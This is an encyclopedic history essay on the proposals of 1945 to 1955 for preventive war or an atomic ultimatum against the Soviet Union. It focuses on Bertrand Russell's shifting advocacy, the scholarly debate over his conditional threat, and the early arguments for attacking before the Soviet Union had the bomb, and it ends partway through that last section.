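# Proposals for preventive war and imposed atomic control, 1945 to 1955

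## The American atomic monopoly and the choices it seemed to offer

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Most people who thought hard about this monopoly expected it to end, and some scientists, philosophers, generals, officials and journalists in America and Britain argued that the West should use it while it lasted. Some wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted to attack outright. Others hoped for a negotiated agreement, which the United States proposed at the United Nations in 1946 as the Baruch Plan. Still others thought the West would have to live with a Soviet bomb and contain Soviet power through patient resistance. The negotiations failed, and the United States never attacked. The debate continued into the mid-1950s, by which time both countries had hydrogen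 bombs.

### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, with Britain as junior partner. The project's scientists tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the Secretary of War that the test had succeeded "beyond the most optimistic expectations" (Groves (1945), *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*). Three weeks later American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, destroying about four square miles of the city, and another on Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

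By then the alliance that had beaten Germany was breaking down. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the attempts at atomic control, date the sharp decline in relations to March 1945, only weeks after the cordial conference at Yalta. The Soviet Union would not let American planes and officers into Poland to fetch freed prisoners of war, and Stalin feared his allies would make a separate peace with Germany. In September the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping the bomb would make his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to deal with, but it did not.

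Byrnes tried cooperation instead. In Moscow that December he obtained Stalin's agreement to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in its first resolution. The Assembly asked it to propose ways to exchange basic scientific information, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect states that complied from those that cheated, through inspection and other means. Within six weeks the press had revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Soviet Union had missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Winston Churchill had spoken at Fulton, Missouri, of an iron curtain across Europe. The UNAEC therefore worked while the two governments whose consent mattered most were losing what trust they had in each other. It became inactive in July 1949.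 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month, surprising most American planners.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 27 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers announce their agreement on a UN atomic commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
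| March 1946 | A State Department committee completes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counter-proposal |
| December 1946 | Ten UNAEC members vote for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| February 1948 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia |
| June 1948 | The Berlin crisis begins |
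| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman orders a review of American aims in peace and war, which produces the paper NSC-68 in April |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a device that draws part of its power from fusion |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a two-stage hydrogen bomb |

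The last two entries show why writers disagree about the date of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give November 1955 in one place and 1953 in another. The 1955 device was the first Soviet two-stage device, a type the Americans had tested in 1952.

### What most people expected

Nearly every proposal of these years was based on some version of the same forecast, that the Soviet Union would get the bomb and that two hostile atomic powers would sooner or later fight. Some of the claims in this forecast had more support than others.

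Nearly everyone agreed that the monopoly would end. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946), the American plan for control drafted in March 1946, treated it as settled that the monopoly "could not be permanent" and left only the timing open to honest disagreement, with guesses ranging from about four years to twenty. Many also believed that any future great war would be atomic, though one could believe this without expecting such a war. George Lincoln, who headed the Joint Strategic Plans Group in Washington, made it a basis of American planning that another war would be an Armageddon and that planners must count on the use of atomic weapons.

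On 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted a war between America and the Soviet Union in a private letter to Gamel Brenan (Russell, 1945, *BRACERS Record Detail for 56411*). He wrote that agreements not to use the bomb were pointless because nobody would keep them, that the Soviet Union was sure to learn soon how to make one, and that Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambition to rule the world. He expected the war to begin with the total destruction of London, last thirty years and leave no civilised people alive. He thought rebuilding would then take about five hundred years.

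Two years later he gave a more political account of how the war might start. In a press statement that the Otago Daily Times carried as *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe* (1947), he said that once the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, it would make demands in China, Persia, Greece and perhaps North Africa. He expected America to resent these demands, probably to the point of risking war. On this account, an atomic war could start without either government wanting one, if the Soviet leaders, once armed, pushed harder in places where America would not give way.

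People who opposed any attack often shared much of this forecast. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt of an atomic arms race in the summer of 1944, a year before the first bomb test, and concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union should start talking at once. Those who disagreed with the forecast mostly disagreed with its last step, that a Soviet bomb would lead to war. George Kennan, the American diplomat in Moscow whose "Long Telegram" of February 1946 shaped official thinking about the Soviet Union, reasoned that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise find a general consensus in the American military of the late 1940s that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a fight.

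### Four terms

A state starts a preventive war when no attack is imminent but it expects a later war to be worse. It makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the enemy is about to strike. For example, an American raid on Soviet airfields in 1947 would have been preventive if the United States had launched it because the Soviet Union would one day have atomic bombs, and pre-emptive if it had done so because Soviet crews were loading their bombers for an attack at dawn.

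Some analysts distinguish pre-emption from preventive war by motive instead of timing. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes pre-emption in their sense as a situation where weapons favour whoever strikes first, so both sides may want to attack out of fear of the other. In a preventive war, only one side wants to fight now, because the balance of forces favours it and will later shift. The study doubts that leaders can separate the two, since war may look inevitable over ten years as well as overnight. President George W. Bush called the 2003 invasion of Iraq a pre-emption, and his critics called it a preventive war. The distinction works well enough for most of the atomic monopoly, because a country without atomic bombs cannot be about to drop them. It is harder to apply to the Berlin crisis of 1948, when many people in the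 West thought that some kind of war was about to break out.

A conditional threat of war is a declared intention to fight if the other side refuses a demand. The military analyst George Eliot proposed one in *If Russia Strikes* (1949), which called on Washington to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. In his study of Russell's record, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), the philosopher Ray Perkins separates the unconditional policy (the West ought to wage war on the Soviet Union now, or very soon) from the conditional one (it ought to wage war unless the Soviet Union, under threat, accepts international controls). He then divides the conditional policy by whether its advocate thinks the Soviet Union will probably agree or probably refuse. This distinction is central to his study because only an advocate who expects refusal is recommending something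 he believes will lead directly to war.

International control means placing atomic materials, plants or weapons under an international authority or a verified agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for example, proposed an authority that would own every uranium mine in the world and run the refineries. The term also covered very different schemes. Bohr asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not specify the institutions that would provide them. Gromyko's plan of June 1946 would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy theirs within three months of the treaty taking effect.

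### Four courses

Those who wanted to threaten war to obtain atomic control hoped for a world in which no country had its own atomic bombs, and they thought the Soviet Union would agree to this only if frightened. In December 1947, Russell told the Royal Empire Society in London that countries wishing to avoid atomic war should form an alliance powerful enough to invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think it would accept. Eliot's ultimatum was narrower, since he threatened the Soviet atomic plants and named the plan the Soviet Union had to sign.

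A simpler proposal was to attack while the monopoly lasted, without seeking a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe list the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons, along with the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, who called for preventive war in print. The political scientist James Burnham, in *The Struggle for the World* (1947), wanted to bring down the Communist state by subversion, or by air strikes on military targets if subversion failed. After the Soviet test ended the monopoly, supporters of an attack spoke of striking while America was still well ahead. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments for and against preventive war, and the case in favour started from the claim that America's effective lead in atomic weapons would never again be as great.

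Officials pursued negotiation for longer than any of the other three choices. In September 1945 the retiring Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, urged President Truman to seek a bargain with Moscow. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he wrote that a man becomes trustworthy only if someone trusts him, and that open distrust would spur the Soviet Union to an all-out effort to build its own bomb. Two months later, before Truman met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, recommended a voluntary first step that would leave the United States unable to use some of its atomic material for bombs without a period of preparation. They wrote that they wanted "no threats of sudden attack hanging over the world". The detailed American plan for atomic control followed in March 1946. Baruch took it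 over in June and added penalties that no veto could block, which remained part of the American offer from then on.

The remaining course was to accept that the Soviet Union would have the bomb and to contain Soviet power, resisting its expansion over the long term without starting a war. Many in the Truman administration thought that diplomacy, alliances and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Europe, could do this. Containment required no decision about the Soviet atomic programme, which could continue while the West pursued these policies.

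*NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council review that Truman ordered after the Soviet atomic test, considered four courses: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It still included war, but it no longer listed an ultimatum to obtain atomic control as a separate option, and it discussed international control in a different section.

### People who moved between them

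Some of the best-known figures supported more than one of these approaches. Byrnes first treated the bomb as leverage against Moscow, but took up a plan for staged cooperation within three months of finding that this did not work. Groves put his name to the voluntary step of November 1945, then told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were going to exist at all, America needed "the best, the biggest and the most". His two positions need not conflict, because the second was conditional, but they show that signing a proposal reveals little about what the signer would do if it failed.

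Russell's position shifted the most. In his letter of September 1945 he wrote that one thing could save the world, an American war on the Soviet Union within two years and a world empire resting on the atomic bomb, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Less than six weeks later he sent the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, a typescript headed "What America Could Do With the Atomic Bomb". In the covering letter, catalogued as *BRACERS Record Detail for 56847* (Russell, 1945), he said he was troubling Attlee only because the matter was overwhelmingly important. The article appeared in the magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October and contained an ultimatum that the Soviet Union join a world confederation or face war. In November, in the House of Lords speech printed as *The international situation* (Russell, 1945), he argued for an international body that would be the sole holder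 of atomic energy, and he expected Moscow to see the point if someone put it convincingly.

In Perkins's reading, Russell publicly supported the conditional threat until the end of 1947 because he believed the Soviet Union would probably give way. He grew doubtful after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, and in a private letter of May 1948 he endorsed the threat while saying that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. The Soviet test of 1949 also changed his outlook, but *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes a considerable delay before his anti-Communism softened at all. In 1955 he wrote the manifesto against the hydrogen bomb that Albert Einstein signed with him.

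## The case for threatening war to obtain international control

The idea that governments might have to control atomic materials by force predates the bomb. In January 1944 the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote to Vannevar Bush about controlling uranium, by force if necessary. Russell reached a similar conclusion within days of Hiroshima and argued for it in public. Between 1945 and 1948, by Perkins's count, Russell produced more than a dozen articles and speeches about the Soviet Union and war. He changed his estimate of the odds several times, but the main steps of his argument stayed much the same.

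### The steps of the argument

Russell started from the premise that the world could not keep both war and civilisation. He was writing *The Atomic Bomb*, now in the Collected Papers of Bertrand Russell, when he heard about Nagasaki, and the Glasgow newspaper *Forward* printed it on 18 August 1945. He predicted that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would destroy every large city, along with the laboratories and seats of government, and leave small farming communities living as people had in the Dark Ages. He did not trust promises not to use the bomb, so he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make it. The authority would take over the world's uranium, the existing bombs and the plants that made them, and keep armed forces strong enough to guard them. He thought no state could then hope to defeat it, and he expected occasional revolts at worst.

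In August 1945 Russell thought that both the United States and the Soviet Union would refuse a scheme for international control, and he called it Utopian. He described a less attractive alternative in which the United States, while its superiority lasted, could insist that every other country disarm or enter a close military alliance with it, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He feared that American respect for international justice would rule this out. By October 1947 the United States had offered the Baruch Plan, and Russell said in a statement carried by the Otago Daily Times that America had proposed the necessary machinery and only Russia had opposed it. He objected to Soviet sovereignty more than to socialism. He was a socialist himself, and the world confederation he had in mind would have taken away the Soviet Union's right to arm and make war but not its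 form of government.

Russell thought persuasion alone would fail because of what had happened in the 1930s. He had supported appeasing Hitler on pacifist grounds, but later decided he had been wrong. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", published in the British journal *Polemic* in the summer of 1946, he argued that a government that gives in to every demand invites larger ones, until it faces one it cannot accept and goes to war anyway. The archive's record of his covering letter shows that five American periodicals rejected the article before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in full that October (Russell (1946), *BR to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

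The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, adds that Russell thought American isolation had encouraged Hitler and American leadership would restrain Stalin. Russell therefore wanted the United States to lead the alliance that would put the ultimatum to Moscow. His argument depends heavily on the comparison between Stalin and Hitler, which he did not defend against people who knew the Soviet Union well. Blitz faults him in particular for never answering Kennan, who warned that threats could make it harder for Moscow to give way.

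Russell also had to explain why the West should fight if the threat failed. In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984) finds a utilitarian argument behind Russell's repeated statements, that a small war in which only one side has atomic bombs is a lesser evil than a huge war later in which both sides have them. Let *d* be the harm of a war now and *D* the harm of a war after the Soviet Union has the bomb. Let *p* be the chance that the Soviet Union refuses the demand, and *q* the chance of the later war if nobody makes the demand. Suppose the West will carry out its threat, and that either agreement or victory ends the danger. Then threatening war does less expected harm than waiting whenever *p* × *d* is smaller than *q* × *D*.

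Russell thought *D* was close to the end of civilisation and *q* was high. The inequality then holds even when *p* is 1, meaning the Soviet Union is certain to refuse. A good chance of agreement makes the policy look much better but is not necessary to justify it. This matters for the later dispute about what he was advocating, because he could lose all hope of Soviet agreement and still have the same reason to threaten war.

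The argument was weakest in its estimates of *q* and *d*. On *q*, Lackey calls the choice between a one-sided war and Soviet domination of the world a false dilemma. Perkins, who is more sympathetic, agrees that Russell at least once underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence. On *d*, Russell assumed that the war would be short, but Lackey thinks it would have ended with the Soviet army occupying Western Europe.

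### From *Cavalcade* to Westminster School

The article Russell had sent to Attlee came out in *Cavalcade* as "Humanity's Last Chance". In it, Russell wrote that he would prefer all the chaos of atomic war to a world under a government as evil as the Nazis'. The day before it came out, he had written to *The Times* about the indictment of German war criminals, comparing its charge of mass deportation with the mass deportations then taking place in Eastern Europe (Russell (1945), *BR to The Times, 19 Oct. 1945*). Lackey connects the ferocity of the article to reports of these deportations.

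He condemned wars in the near future in general but made one exception, for a group of nations setting up an international military government. Lackey complains that the article refers back to a list of conditions for a justifiable war that it does not contain. Perkins finds four of them in the text:

- a state refuses to join the world government and nobody can persuade it peacefully;
- the world government can win the war without completely exhausting itself;
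- the world government is democratic;
- the war is meant to set up a system in which wars are less likely than they are now.

Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union had time for mature consideration and still refused, all his conditions would be met, and "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." A casus belli is an event that justifies a war. The sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that he only wanted Soviet agreement. A refused ultimatum would already have given the West a reason to fight, but Russell seems to have assumed that the West would want another one.

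Near the end of the same article, he admitted that the confederation was Utopian, because the United States would have to surrender its own sovereignty. As a much milder second best, he proposed that the United States keep its monopoly for the present and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make atomic bombs. Perkins sees this as anticipating NATO, which was founded in 1949.

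By 1947 the demand had narrowed from joining a confederation to accepting international control, and Russell was publicly hopeful. In a speech printed in January 1948 he said it was highly probable that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world insisted on control to the point of going to war. If it did not, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. He also told the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947 that the world might survive a war fought soon. Yet *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, the press agency NZPA's report of that address, reports him as saying that another world war in which one side or the other had the bomb would probably end all human, animal and vegetable life. If he meant this literally, any such war the West threatened would probably have destroyed the West too. In private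 he was also less hopeful about the threat. Nine days before the address, he had written to Einstein that the only hope of peace, and a slender one, lay in frightening Russia.

After the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, this doubt appeared in his published work. In March he repeated the threat in the *New Leader* without saying whether he thought it would succeed. "The Outlook for Mankind", published in *Horizon* in April, listed six possible futures and ranked the four he thought likely enough to consider. An agreement to divide the world into zones came first, followed by an early war won by America, a Soviet victory, and a drawn war, which he presumably put last because each side would then prepare for the next one. He thought only obvious Western strength could prevent a war, but he doubted that it would and said he expected one.

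On 5 May Russell wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist at Berkeley who had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union (Russell (1948), *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*). Russell agreed with all the paper's assumptions and said that its proposal was in effect his own, since the Soviet government would see compulsory inspection as an act of war, which legally it would be. He added that talks with professional strategists had slightly changed his views. Nicholas Griffin, who edited the letter, takes the strategists to be people at the Imperial Defence College. They had told Russell that the West would be in a better position in a few years, that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs by then, and that Western Europe's economic recovery and military integration should go further before a war began. They also said that neither air power nor atomic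 bombs could at that time stop the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover.

This advice went against the usual argument for early action, which treated the monopoly as a wasting asset, one to use early because its value shrinks with time. The strategists thought the West's overall position would improve for a while, even if the monopoly would not last for ever. In the terms used above, they had persuaded Russell that *d* was larger than he had thought and would fall if the West waited. They were badly wrong about the Soviet bomb, which came less than sixteen months later.

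Russell thought a Soviet occupation of Western Europe would send practically the whole educated population to labour camps, and he pointed to what had happened to Polish intellectuals. He expected that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because the Soviet Union would be out of range. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while", he wrote, adding that Communism must be wiped out. But he thought it would be "an immeasurable boon" if waiting made it possible to defend the existing lines in Germany and Italy. He supported the threat although he expected the Soviet Union to refuse and war to follow, and he hoped he was wrong about the refusal. Critics who quote only the sentence about Communism leave out his doubts about when to fight, though he still thought a war would be worthwhile.

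Blitz attributes the letter's tone to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which he says had begun a few weeks earlier. The full blockade began only in the last week of June, about seven weeks after Russell wrote. The Soviet authorities had been interfering with traffic into the city since the end of March, so Berlin may have been on Russell's mind, but the coup in Czechoslovakia seems at least as likely a cause. Churchill, by then leader of the Opposition, also spoke privately of an ultimatum that year.

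Russell gave his most notorious talk at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948, in the fifth month of the Berlin blockade. In the talk itself he recommended strengthening the Western Alliance as fast as possible, in the hope that the Russians would see they could not win a war. He did not propose an ultimatum. But he saw very little hope that nations would set up a world armed force by agreement, and he said the Western Alliance, as the core of such a force, "must impose itself upon the whole world". Perkins thinks Russell may have meant a display of strength followed by decades of re-education, since he went on to suggest changes in Soviet schools and foreign tours for intelligent Russians.

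Someone then asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. According to the printed record, Russell answered that there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war after it had them, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars seemed clear to him. A listener asked how he knew the war would be short, and he replied that people who knew had told him atomic bombs would very quickly defeat the Russian war effort. In May he had told Marseille that the best experts thought atomic bombs could not save Western Europe from invasion. The two claims are not strictly contradictory, since he also thought America would win in the end, but his audience would have got a much more reassuring picture of the war than Marseille did.

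### Threatening and advocating

One of the boys in the audience was Nigel Lawson, later Chancellor of the Exchequer. More than fifty years afterwards, in letters to *The Economist* that Blitz quotes, he recalled Russell arguing on humanitarian grounds that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Griffin replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition about Soviet policy. Lawson answered that Russell had expected the policy to continue, so the condition made no difference. Griffin responded that Russell wanted to continue containment, backed by a threat of war, which was not the same as advocating an attack.

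The text better supports Griffin's reading. Russell thought the condition important enough to italicize before publication, one of the few corrections he made to the typescript. Blitz suggests that Lawson remembered the three alternatives from the question period but forgot a fourth from the main talk, in which Western strength keeps the peace and the Soviet Union eventually accepts control. The eventual Soviet acceptance is partly Blitz's own reconstruction, though Russell clearly hoped to deter a war. Lawson's version is still useful because it explains why several newspapers also reported the talk as a call for war. Russell had also written in April that he expected one. But Lawson's version cannot explain why Russell spent the talk recommending defensive preparations if he wanted to attack at once.

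Perkins answers by distinguishing unconditional from conditional calls for war. He finds no unconditional call in Russell's record, and only one conditional call that Russell made while expecting a refusal, the letter to Marseille. In Perkins's account, Russell was hopeful until the end of 1947. This explains much of the order of events. As Russell's confidence fell in 1948, he dropped the open ultimatum from his public statements. He returned to it in September 1949, after the Berlin blockade had ended and before the West knew about the Soviet test, when he wrote that the West should insist on control "even to the point of war, if necessary". By then he had some hope that the Russians would become more amenable. Some of the evidence fits Perkins's account less well. The *Cavalcade* article gave no odds of Soviet agreement, and Russell was already calling the hope slender in his November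 1947 letter to Einstein, before his optimistic address to the Royal Empire Society.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, denies that these distinctions matter morally. He argues that every intentional action has conditions, because nobody acts when he is sure to fail, so an "unconditional" preventive war is an empty idea. This seems to miss what Perkins had in mind. The conditions of a surprise attack are all on the attacker's side, while an ultimatum gives the other side a way to avoid the war. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, accepts Lackey's point about intentional action but says the two policies still clearly differ morally.

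Lackey's other argument is harder to answer. He imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The killer is equally wicked whether he thinks the chance of meeting one is five per cent or ten. Lackey concludes that we should judge a conditional intention by the act it commits someone to, and that Russell's belief that the Soviets would comply does little to excuse him. If probabilities matter at all, the actual ones matter rather than Russell's estimates, and he had very little information about how the Soviet leaders would react.

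Perkins replied with a third killer, who thinks the chance is 95 per cent. This man seems worse than the others, especially if they would have given up the plan had they thought the chance so high. Perkins also thought Russell had good grounds for optimism, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union, its forces were demobilising, and only the West had the bomb. Lackey's killer also gains nothing for anyone, whereas Russell was closer to a man who accepts a slight risk of committing murder because he reasonably believes it is the only way to prevent a near-certain massacre. This correction is fair, but it bases the defence on the size of the disaster Russell hoped to prevent instead of the chance of compliance. A large enough disaster would also excuse the letter to Marseille, which Perkins calls morally offensive.

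Lackey also raises an objection that neither of Russell's defenders fully answers. The Soviet leaders would have given way only if they believed the threat, and he suspects they would have believed it only if the American president had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. If he is right, Russell was asking for either a bluff that would have failed or a binding commitment to wage a murderous war if the Soviets refused.

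Blitz argues that no version of Russell's policy should be called "preventive war". He distinguishes advocating something, which means having it as a goal, from threatening it as a means to another goal. A police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty wants a confession, but a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Russell was like the police officer, whereas John von Neumann, the mathematician who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once, set no condition that Moscow could meet. Blitz's reading explains why Russell could sincerely say he was trying to prevent war. It also fits Russell's ranking in *Horizon*, which put a peaceful division of the world above any victory.

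It explains less well what was supposed to happen after a refusal. Blitz first wrote that under Russell's policy the West should "conditionally threaten war" if the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Perkins, replying in *Russell and Preventive War*, objected that this wording suggested the West would only threaten war, when Russell meant that it would go to war. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz changed the wording to "threaten to wage war" and argued that governments should decide again before fighting, in case circumstances had changed. A second decision may be wise, but Russell did not propose one. He wanted the alliance to tell the Soviet Union plainly that it would go to war with any country that refused, and a Soviet government that expected a second decision would have had less reason to give way.

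Blitz also borrows an idea from the ethicist R. M. Hare, who argued that it can sometimes be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do. This argument would help someone who thought the war itself was unjustified. Russell told Marseille that the war would be worth the harm it would cause, so he did not need Hare's argument to justify threatening it.

Blitz's term, a conditional threat of war, describes most of what Russell published more accurately, since Russell asked for an ultimatum and the Soviet Union could have avoided war by accepting it. Perkins is right that the policy included going to war if the Soviet Union refused. His claim that Russell proposed the threat only when he thought it might work fits the public statements, though not perfectly, but the letter to Marseille suggests that Russell's support for the policy did not depend on thinking it might work. Lackey's reading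 explains the letter best, but it does not explain as well why Russell stopped publicly asking for an open ultimatum when he lost confidence in it.

### The denials and the 1959 interview

The *Daily Worker* reported the Westminster talk under the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". The next week Russell wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war with Russia, but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force if necessary and to make this perfectly clear to Moscow. In his 1950 Nobel Prize lecture he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks. In 1951 he told the *New Statesman* that at the time of the Baruch proposal he had thought threats might induce the Russians to accept it. In 1953 he wrote to *The Nation* that the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was a Communist invention.

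Perkins and Blitz both think these early denials were accurate if "preventive war" means an immediate attack. But Russell usually presented the threat as a response to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, which left out the ultimatum in *Cavalcade* eight months before the plan existed.

In 1954 Marseille published the letter of 1948, with Russell's permission, in the *Saturday Review*. Russell replied on the same page that he had thought the threat of war might compel the Russians to accept control. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which he said that he did not think they would yield. In March 1959 John Freeman asked him on BBC television whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", Russell answered. He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted great pressure on the Soviet Union and had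 thought it might be necessary to fight if it kept refusing. Freeman asked whether he would have been prepared to use atomic weapons on the Russians. Russell said that he would, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". This is strong evidence that the policy was not a bluff, although he was speaking more than ten years after the event.

When a reader pointed out that this contradicted the letter to *The Nation*, Russell said he had completely forgotten ever wanting a policy of threats. His 1969 autobiography repeated this claim and mentioned only two occasions when he had advocated the policy, both in 1948: the private letter and a talk he had not expected the press to dissect. He said his chief defence was that he had thought Russia very likely to yield.

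The record contradicts most of this. Russell had made the proposal repeatedly and in print since 1945, and in 1948 he doubted that it would work. He also cannot have forgotten the policy by 1953, since his letter to *The Nation* referred readers to the *New Statesman* letter in which he had admitted to it. His biographer Ronald Clark concluded that he was trying to hide his bellicose period. Perkins thinks Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille. When it came out, in Perkins's view, Russell admitted to a milder version of the policy to draw attention away from it, because he was becoming a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks Russell was simply exasperated and had stopped caring about a distinction that had no practical use once both sides had hydrogen bombs.

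Perkins's explanation shows why most of the errors make the policy look briefer, more private and more hopeful than it was. Blitz's fits the 1959 interview better, because a man protecting his reputation would be unlikely to tell a television audience that he had advocated preventive war and did not repent. Both may be partly right. Russell was 86 at the time of the interview and 97 when the last volume of the autobiography appeared.

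### Einstein's alternative

Einstein agreed with Russell about the danger and the need for a world government, and he also disliked the Soviet dictatorship. In an article for the *Atlantic Monthly* that Blitz quotes, he proposed inviting the Russians to join a world government with authority to provide security. If they were unwilling, he thought the other countries should go ahead without them, still aiming to bring them in later. He did not propose threatening the Soviet Union if it stayed out.

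Blitz traces the disagreement between Einstein and Russell partly to their different views on when a pacifist may support a war. Both thought wars were evil but accepted that a few were necessary. Einstein would support war against an enemy that set out to destroy life as such, as the Nazis had. Russell would also support war against an enemy that would destroy civilisation by eliminating its educated class, as he told Marseille a Soviet occupation would. Einstein also thought more about the Soviet people, who had lost so many lives in the war, while Russell thought more about their leaders.

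Russell would probably have said that Einstein's plan postponed the main problem. A world government without the Soviet Union could not stop the Soviets from making atomic bombs, so there would soon be two atomic powers and the world government would never have the sole power that Russell thought essential. Blitz adds, on Russell's behalf, that states had accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars, and that a scheme that avoided the hardest problem would not persuade them to give up more. Blitz thinks this disagreement is why Russell declined to work with Einstein at the time.

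But Russell's second-best proposal of October 1945, an American alliance open to any country that gave up making the bomb, was close to Einstein's. So was much of his advice in 1948, when he told the West to build up its alliance and said that he would prefer world government by consent. They still differed over what the alliance should do if the Soviet Union stayed outside. Russell wanted to frighten it into joining, while Einstein was willing to wait. Einstein's plan would fail only if a period with two atomic powers turned out to be as dangerous as Russell believed.

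### After the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended any prospect of a one-sided war, and Russell stopped calling for an ultimatum. In March 1950 he still held that war was preferable to the Kremlin ruling the whole world, and for a time he supported building hydrogen bombs as a deterrent. His view changed after tests had shown what hydrogen bombs could do and both sides were developing them. In August 1954 he wrote in the *Saturday Review* that organised war had become incompatible with the survival of the human race. Two months later, in his reply to Marseille, he said that people who still advocated war were living in a fool's paradise, though he continued to oppose appeasement and any slackening of rearmament.

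Russell's reasoning changed less than his politics. He had always said that a war for world government was justifiable only if the right side could win it without exhausting itself, and he no longer believed that anyone could. The manifesto he signed with Einstein in 1955 asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes (quoted in Blitz, 2000). Unlike Einstein, Russell had to give up something he had said in the 1940s to sign it, because the manifesto ruled out the exception on which he had based his ultimatum.

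Others saw the same weapons as a reason for hope. Churchill told Parliament in March 1955 that the hydrogen bomb, unlike the atomic bomb, had put events beyond human control, but that safety might prove to be "the sturdy child of terror". R. V. Jones, who had worked in British intelligence, quoted this in a letter to *The Spectator* (Jones (1996), *Safety and survival*) and recalled that the world somehow seemed safer when he and some colleagues learned of the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. Russell did not trust a balance of terror to last. He still wanted an international authority, and now hoped that neutral countries, especially India, would study the effects of a nuclear war and persuade the two powers to step back. India was unable to take up the proposal, and Russell dropped it in the second half of the 1950s.

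## The case for attacking before the Soviet Union was armed

Russell's ultimatum would have given the Soviet Union a way to avoid war, but some Americans who shared his forecast saw little value in offering one. They wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet atomic programme, or Soviet power altogether, before the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs. Their argument relied on several guesses, though not on how the Soviet government would respond to an ultimatum.

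### A war won now or lost later

The argument started from the premise that the American atomic monopoly was temporary. The United States could use it before the Soviet Union built its own bomb, but could not save it for later.

Building bombs faster than the Soviet Union would not have protected American cities. TIME pointed out just after Hiroshima that higher production meant little if 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. It repeated the point in 1950, reporting that most military men thought the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American technology and industry. The United States could then have ten times as many and still lose its cities. On this view, the American advantage would end once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to do such damage, perhaps years before its stockpile matched the American one.

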